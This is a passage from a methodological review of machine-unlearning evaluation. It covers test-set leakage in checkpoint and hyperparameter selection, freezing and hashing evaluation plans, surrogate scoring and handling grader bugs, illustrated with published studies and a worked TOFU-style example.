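The final evaluation used 888 forget examples and 1,778 retain examples. Yao calls the screening data a "subset" and the final data the "full held-out splits", but never says that the final evaluation excludes the 200 screening examples, so these may count in both the screen and the final evaluation.

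If they do, the published figures show how much this matters for the forget loss. The average is 1.530 on the 200 screening examples and 1.557 on all 888, so the average on the remaining 688 is

$$\frac{888 \times 1.557 - 200 \times 1.530}{688} \approx 1.565.$$

Excluding the screening examples would change the reported forget loss by only 0.008, whereas the last ten training steps changed it by 0.270. Sampling error is unlikely to have changed the choice of checkpoint, because the share of examples below the range was 57.5% at step 40 and 28% at step 50, and the standard error with 200 examples is about 3.5 points.

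### Differences that survive a change of rule

Some rankings of unlearning methods are much more stable. *K-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, still reveal personal information after unlearning. The choice of unlearning method explained 64% of the variance in its main score. How the researchers taught the model the information explained only 0.1%, and the same method ranked first with both teaching procedures. Rankings were also similar across base models, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.94.

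These results are evidence that comparisons of unlearning methods are not mostly noise. However, the analysis varied the base model, the way of teaching the information and the scoring rule, but not the checkpoint or the data used for selection. The scoring rule affected which methods qualified. One version of *K-Bench* accepts a method only if it stays stable and preserves enough of what the model should keep. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method FLAT passed only the lenient form of this test, with 73% retention.

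A gap between methods can also be too large for any selection rule to close. Muizz and colleagues tested unlearning with only five images of the class to forget. On CIFAR-10, SSD had a Δ of 89.85 with the settings chosen for the full set of images. They then retuned its main hyperparameter for the five-image case, using the retrained model to find the best value. This strongly favoured SSD, but its Δ was still 87.5, while UnAct had a Δ of 0.21 without any new tuning.

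### The missing measurement of leakage

To measure leakage directly, a researcher would need a validation score and a test score for every candidate. They would pick one model by each score and compare the two models on fresh questions. The difference between the test-selected model's original test score and its score on the fresh questions would show how much selection inflated its result.

Several unlearning studies report only one side of the comparison between selecting on validation data and selecting on test data. Rezaei et al. and Ożóg et al. chose settings on validation data but don't report which settings they would have chosen on the test data. Triantafillou et al. tuned the older methods on the competition's final score and don't report a validation-based alternative.

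Researchers could measure how much the selection rule changes the results without training anything new. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 models, many of them candidates from unlearning runs. A researcher could repeatedly split the evaluation questions in half, choose a model on one half and score it on the other. When Chang, Zhang and Wu did this for ordinary fine-tuning, almost all of the apparent gain disappeared.

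The closest result in unlearning comes from the three extra classes in the UnAct study. Besides testing the settings carried over from the five main classes, Muizz and colleagues searched all the settings for the one with the lowest Δ on each extra class. The table shows Δ with the carried-over settings and then with the best ones:

| Forgotten class | SSD | LFSSD | UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby (CIFAR-100) | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.39, 0.22 | 1.25, 0.74 |
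| Lamp (CIFAR-100) | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Household electrical devices (CIFAR-20) | 0.38, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.35 | 1.19, 0.98 |

Choosing on the class itself lowered Δ by 0.12 points on average and by 0.51 at most. The ranking of the methods changed only for lamps, where LFSSD moved from last to first. It improved by 0.07 points, which corresponds to about seven of the 9,900 retained test images.

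This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage. A setting may do better on one class because it suits that class or because of luck, and the table can't distinguish the two. The carried-over settings also depend on the test data, because Muizz and colleagues chose them using test accuracy on nearly the same retained images. All the results come from a single training seed.

### A measured case from metric learning

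Metric learning trains a model to place images of the same kind close together, so that a user can search for similar pictures. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most papers in this field had no validation set. Researchers checked test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the best result. Some papers instead used a fixed number of training steps, but it was unclear how that number was chosen, and they still tuned hyperparameters on the test data.

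Musgrave and colleagues retested 13 training losses. They also tested a version of one loss that selects harder training examples. They tuned each loss by cross-validation, splitting the training classes into four groups and validating on each group in turn after training on the other three. After 50 rounds of tuning, they trained with the best settings ten times and scored the models on separate test classes.

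Earlier papers had often reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. In the new experiments, the improvements were small or absent. The figures below show how often the most similar test image belonged to the right class, using the combined output of the four cross-validation models:

| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Best of the other losses |
|---|---|---|
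| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The largest relative improvement in this table is less than 5%. Musgrave and colleagues conclude that the field's progress was mostly an illusion.

This experiment can't show how much of the apparent progress came from selecting on test data, because it also corrected several other problems. Earlier papers had used different networks for different methods. Before any metric learning, one common network scored 51.1% on the bird dataset and another scored 41.1%. Papers also differed in how they cropped images and how many numbers they used to represent each one.

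An influential 2016 paper had also implemented the old losses poorly. Its code used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and set an important hyperparameter to 1, when the best value was usually around 0.1. Many later papers copied the resulting low scores instead of rerunning the old losses. Musgrave and colleagues attribute the huge claimed improvements to these low scores.

A rough calculation also suggests that luck in choosing a checkpoint contributed little. The bird dataset has about 5,900 test images, so at 68% accuracy the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. Choosing the best of 27 equally good candidates with independent errors would add about 1.2 points to the measured accuracy, far too little to double it. Years of redesigning methods against the same test images could have added more, but an experiment that corrects everything at once can't measure that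 effect separately.

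## Freezing the choice before the final test

Researchers can keep test results from influencing a study by making every decision before they read any. Freezing means fixing the configuration, the selection rule and the test procedure at that point and leaving them unchanged afterwards. The plan has to cover more than hyperparameters, because any open decision lets someone react to a test score:

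| What to fix | What can happen if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Data splits | Someone moves a difficult author out of the test set |
| Search ranges and budget | One method gets ten more trials after a poor result |
| Selection score, with any limit on lost utility | A new weight on utility makes another candidate win |
| Tie-breaking | Several candidates tie, and someone picks the one with the best test score |
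| Seeds | The study reports the best three runs out of five |
| Prompts | New instructions to the model lower its forget score |
| Scoring code | The grader becomes stricter after a disappointing result |
| Planned comparison | The study leads with whichever of six measures favours its own method |

Scoring code can change results without anyone noticing. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) studied when a language model can stop reasoning early without losing accuracy. They found that if one software package was missing, their grader silently switched to a simpler comparison, which marked 0.5 as wrong when the reference answer was ½. They changed the grader so that it cannot run without the package.

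A language model judge is harder to freeze. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) note that their judge, which runs on OpenAI's servers, can give the same answer different grades even with a fixed seed. Researchers should therefore record the judge's name and prompt and keep every grade it gives.

The plan for the comparison should include the standard for success. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 stopping rules against three standards they had fixed in advance. The most cautious standard required a rule to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, save at least 10% of the tokens and save tokens in at least 80% of the test settings. On the training problems, 478 rules met this standard, but none met it on the development problems, which were to decide the outcome. Two of the three benchmarks had only six and eight development problems per seed, so noise may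 explain part of the difference. Mo and colleagues reported the empty result, as they had promised to do. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) fixed the accuracy below which a training run counts as a failure before they generated any runs.

### Tuning on a cheaper score

Yüce and colleagues developed ATWU, a method that learns which tokens in the forget set carry the information to remove. In their final evaluation, a judge grades answers to several paraphrases of each question, and for forget-set questions only the most revealing answer counts. One evaluation pass costs about $180 in judge fees, so they tuned on a cheaper surrogate score, extraction strength on the retain set minus that on the forget set. On TOFU, they ran 50 trials per method on a one-billion-parameter model. For the eight-billion-parameter model,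 they kept the settings from those trials and tried five learning rates. They used the judge only on the final checkpoints.

This procedure can't pick a candidate directly for a lucky grade from the judge. But the surrogate and the final score use the same forget and retain sets, so some luck can carry over. For *k* equally good candidates with independent errors, the expected bias in the final score is

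$$\text{bias} = \rho\, s\, m_k,$$

where ρ is the correlation between a candidate's errors on the two scores and s is the standard deviation of the error in the final score. If ρ is 0.5, choosing among 27 candidates on 400 questions gives a bias of 2.3 points instead of 4.6. Using different questions for the surrogate would bring ρ close to zero.

A surrogate can also favour the wrong models. The table gives results for the smaller model on forget10. Judged quality is the percentage drop in the judge's forget score minus the percentage drop in its retain score.

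| Method | Surrogate score | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |
| FUNDIAL (applies UNDIAL to nouns) | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| SimNPO | 0.632 | 33.9 |
| NPO | 0.627 | 54.6 |
| JensUn (uses a bounded forget loss) | 0.537 | 82.8 |

ATWU and FUNDIAL have almost the same surrogate score, but ATWU's judged quality is more than twice as high. JensUn has the lowest surrogate score and the highest judged quality, although its general writing became much more repetitive. These comparisons are between methods, but tuning only needs the surrogate to rank trials of the same method correctly. A researcher could check whether it does before freezing the plan by having the judge grade a few trials of each method on validation questions.

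Yüce and colleagues used the surrogate to make every choice except one. On RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget real public figures, they rejected the top trial of a competing method, SatImp, because it hadn't forgotten enough. Its ROUGE score on the forget questions was 0.132, so they took the second-best trial, which scored 0.069. But the trials they kept for DPO, NPO and SimNPO scored 0.499, 0.236 and 0.218, so a fixed limit that excluded 0.132 would have excluded these three too. Writing the limit down before the search would have exposed this inconsistency.

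### Choosing a checkpoint again for each seed

Freezing the hyperparameters doesn't settle which checkpoint to use, since two seeds can reach the same amount of forgetting at different steps. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) introduced SCALPEL, which finds internal features linked to the authors to be forgotten and subtracts them while the model runs. They first ran a separate hyperparameter search for each of seven methods on three models. They then froze the winning settings and repeated the whole process with five seeds, including the fine-tuning that teaches the model about those authors. For each seed, they chose the intervention strength again, or the checkpoint for GradDiff and RMU.

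This is compatible with freezing if the rule stays the same and reads only validation data. The search used the rule of maximising

$$\text{margin} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{retain}} + P_{\text{holdout}}) - P_{\text{forget}},$$

where each P is the average probability that the model gives to the correct answers in one set of questions. The forget questions came from forget05, TOFU's ten-author task. When they chose again for each seed, Zehavi and colleagues also used a threshold from that seed's retrained model. In the search, such a threshold served to reject collapsed checkpoints, those with a forget probability below a tenth of the threshold. The second selection therefore needs a retrained model, and it evidently reads the same forget questions again, because those questions were identical for all seeds.

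The final results are for forget10. TOFU's larger forget sets contain the smaller ones, so half of the final forget authors had already influenced the selection. Zehavi and colleagues write that they never selected on test metrics, but their main figures plot the probability of correct answers on the forget set, which is the same kind of measurement used in the margin. Averaging five seeds doesn't remove the resulting bias, because all five choices favour candidates that do well on the same questions. The effect on SCALPEL's results is probably small, since the figures show a whole curve of intervention strengths, but GradDiff and RMU appear only at their selected points.

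They also changed one setting by hand after the search. At the learning rate the search selected, GradDiff collapsed during the first epoch, so every checkpoint saved at the end of an epoch was useless. They shortened the run to one epoch and saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, which helped GradDiff, a competing method. They applied the change to every model and seed and disclosed it as their only departure from the search results.

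### Test data held by someone else

Organisers can keep the test data to themselves, as they did in the NeurIPS competition, so that researchers can't adjust their choices in response to it. This is harder than usual in unlearning because the method needs the forget set as input. Organisers can give out the forget set and hide only the test questions, or they can ask for code and run it themselves on a forget set that no entrant has seen. In both cases they should limit the number of submissions, because entrants can learn about hidden data from repeated scores.

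Keeping test labels out of model selection doesn't protect results reported on another split. Vedernikov (2026), in *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, used unlearning to improve models that judge from video how engaged a person is. The forget set contained the people whose clips the model fitted worst, because their labels might be unreliable. Vedernikov reports using no test labels to rank people, build the forget set or choose hyperparameters. The DAiSEE results come from the test split. EngageNet's test labels aren't public, so its results come from the validation split, whose labels could still have influenced the settings.

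The study also presents the removal of three people as its main result, and this size gave the best accuracy on both datasets among the three tried (one, three and five). On EngageNet, removing three people beat removing five by 0.37 percentage points, or about four of the 1,071 validation clips. Vedernikov reports all three sizes, so readers can see how little the choice affects accuracy. Naming the main size in advance would have ruled out the possibility that it was chosen for its accuracy.

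### What a hash proves

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common type, is usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. A researcher can publish the hash of a plan before the test and the plan afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and a match is strong evidence that the plan hasn't changed. Competition organisers can do the same with a secret test set to show that they didn't alter it after seeing the entries.

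The hash alone doesn't show when the researcher wrote the plan. Mo and colleagues recorded theirs in their own repository and state that they didn't deposit it with an outside registry, so readers must trust their dates. A registry or a journal can supply an independent date. Even then, a researcher could register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, so the registry should eventually make every plan public.

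A hash also doesn't show that the plan was free of test information. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested an AI agent that answers business questions by querying a database. Before the final test, Lee found five phrases in the agent's synonym list that matched 16 of the 80 test questions and none of the development or validation questions. The phrases could only have come from the test set. Lee deleted them, and all the recorded hashes still matched. But deleting them couldn't undo other design decisions made with knowledge of the test, so Lee describes the result as a frozen evaluation "with disclosed prior exposure" rather than a clean test.

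### One test run, and validation scores that look too good

Lee ran each of six systems once on the 80 test questions and ruled out further test runs. One component of the agent decided when to withhold an answer or pass the question to a larger model, using a threshold Lee had chosen on the validation data. The component raised the success rate from 72.5% to 73.8% on the validation data, a gain of one question, but lowered it from 56.2% to 53.7% on the test, a loss of two. Lee reported the failure and didn't try another threshold, because checking one would have required a second test run.

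Lee had used the validation set seven times during development, so he or she calls every validation score optimistic and reports it only beside the matching test score. The full agent's success rate fell by 20 points from the validation set to the test set. Reuse probably explains only part of the drop, because a larger model that Lee prompted without any of the agent's rules also fell by 17.5 points. The test questions were apparently harder. Reporting both scores for an untuned baseline helps readers separate these two causes.

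### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two unlearning methods, A and B, on a task like TOFU with 200 fictitious authors and 20 four-option questions about each. The researcher uses one group of authors as a practice request and another for the final request:

| Authors | Questions | During tuning | In the final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 practice authors | 400 | Forget set | Retain set |
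| 20 final authors | 400 | Not used | Forget set |
| 20 others | 400 | Validation data for utility | Not used |
| 20 others | 400 | Not used | Test data for utility |
| 120 others | 2,400 | Retain set | Retain set |

The forgetting scores use reworded versions of the forget questions, which the researcher writes before tuning starts. Each method gets 27 configurations and ten checkpoints per run, or 270 candidates. The selection rule has four steps:

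1. Reject any candidate that keeps less than 95% of the original model's accuracy on the utility questions.
2. Count any forget accuracy below 25% as 25%, so that a model gains nothing by doing worse than guessing.
3. Find the lowest forget accuracy, and treat every candidate within two points of it as tied.
4. Among the tied candidates, take the one with the highest utility. If there is still a tie, take the one with the fewest training steps.

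If three candidates pass the first step with forget accuracies of 26%, 27% and 31%, the first two are tied. If their utility scores are 88% and 90%, the rule picks the second.

The rule yields one configuration and one epoch for each method. The researcher then writes the final plan, which includes these settings, five new seeds, the exact prompts, the grader and its software versions. The planned comparison is the difference in forget accuracy, averaged over the seeds. The researcher may claim that A forgets more only if the 95% interval excludes zero and A's utility is no more than two points lower. The interval treats the 20 authors as the sample, because questions about the same author aren't independent. Finally, the researcher deposits the plan and the hashes of all the files with a registry.

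Each final run starts from the original model and unlearns the final authors. The epoch is frozen too, because choosing a checkpoint again for each seed would require setting aside some of the reworded questions about those authors. Once all ten models are finished, the researcher runs the test on them in one batch and saves every answer.

Suppose A's forget accuracy is 30% and B's is 36%. If the difference has a standard deviation of 12 points across the 20 authors, its standard error is 12/√20, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval is 6 ± 5.6, or 0.4 to 11.6 points, so the researchers may claim that A forgets more, provided A's utility also meets the condition. They report the results for each seed, the number of candidates, both validation scores (marked as optimistic) and any departure from the plan.

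### When someone finds a bug after the test

Now suppose the researcher discovers that the grader marks the answer "B." as wrong because of the full stop. On the forget side, a wrong answer counts as successful forgetting. Method A gave 20 correct answers in this form out of 2,000, and method B gave none. Because the answers are saved, the researcher can correct the grader and rescore all ten models without rerunning them. A's forget accuracy rises to 31%, and the interval, at the same width, becomes −0.6 to 10.6 points. It now includes zero, so the researcher can't claim a difference. The report should lead with the corrected result and also give the first one.

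The researcher also used the same grader to choose the settings and so has to repeat the selection on the saved validation answers. If the same candidates win, nothing else has to change. If another candidate wins, the researcher would have to train its final model after seeing the test results. The cleanest solution is to create 20 new authors, teach them to the original model and use them for a second test. If that isn't practical, the study can reuse the old test but should label the result as a second run.

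A bug in training should be handled the same way. If the software ignored B's retain weight, for example, the researcher should restore the weight specified in the frozen plan and change nothing else. Removing faulty test questions, however, doesn't require a new model. The researcher should decide which questions are faulty without looking at how each method answered them, and report results with and without the faulty questions.

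People tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them, so every check should cover all the methods. Lee lists six scoring errors, with the rule before and after each correction. Two of the corrections changed the main scores. For the later four, Lee rescored the saved answers and confirmed that the main scores stayed the same. Mo and colleagues traced a difference of 0.39 points between two versions of their baseline to one wrongly graded problem and one unfinished answer. They showed that the difference couldn't affect their conclusion, because every rule that saved 10% of the tokens lost at least 2.66 points of accuracy, and the limit was one point.

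### What freezing costs

In the worked example, tuning takes 54 unlearning runs and the final comparison takes ten, so the final stage adds about 19% more runs. Most of the computation goes into tuning every method properly, which a fair study needs anyway. Zehavi and colleagues ran 21 searches that took between 4 and 24 hours each on an H100 chip, or roughly 130 to 500 hours in total by their figures. Their final stage also took a lot of computation, because it required fine-tuning 30 reference models, two for each combination of five seeds and three base models.

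A separate test set also leaves fewer questions for each purpose. Lee's agent beat the larger model by 23.7 percentage points on 80 questions, with a 95% interval from 11.2 to 37.5. Those questions came from ten templates, and when Lee treated the templates as the sample, the interval ran from −12.5 to 56.2. Lee based the claim on the planned interval but also reported the wider one, and concluded that the direction of the effect was better supported than its size. In the worked example, halving the interval's width would take about 80 final authors instead of 20.

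Freezing the choice doesn't remove what researchers already know about a public benchmark. TOFU's questions have been online since 2024, and anyone who designs a method now has probably read which earlier methods did well on forget10. A researcher can therefore follow a frozen plan perfectly and still benefit from years of other people's test results. The pretraining data of models trained since 2024 may also include text about the fictitious authors. If so, even a model retrained without the forget set would contain some information about them. Creating new fictitious authors solves both problems, and a language model can do this with little effort. MMLU and the Harry Potter novels have no such replacement, so a frozen study that uses them can only rule out leakage from its own test runs.
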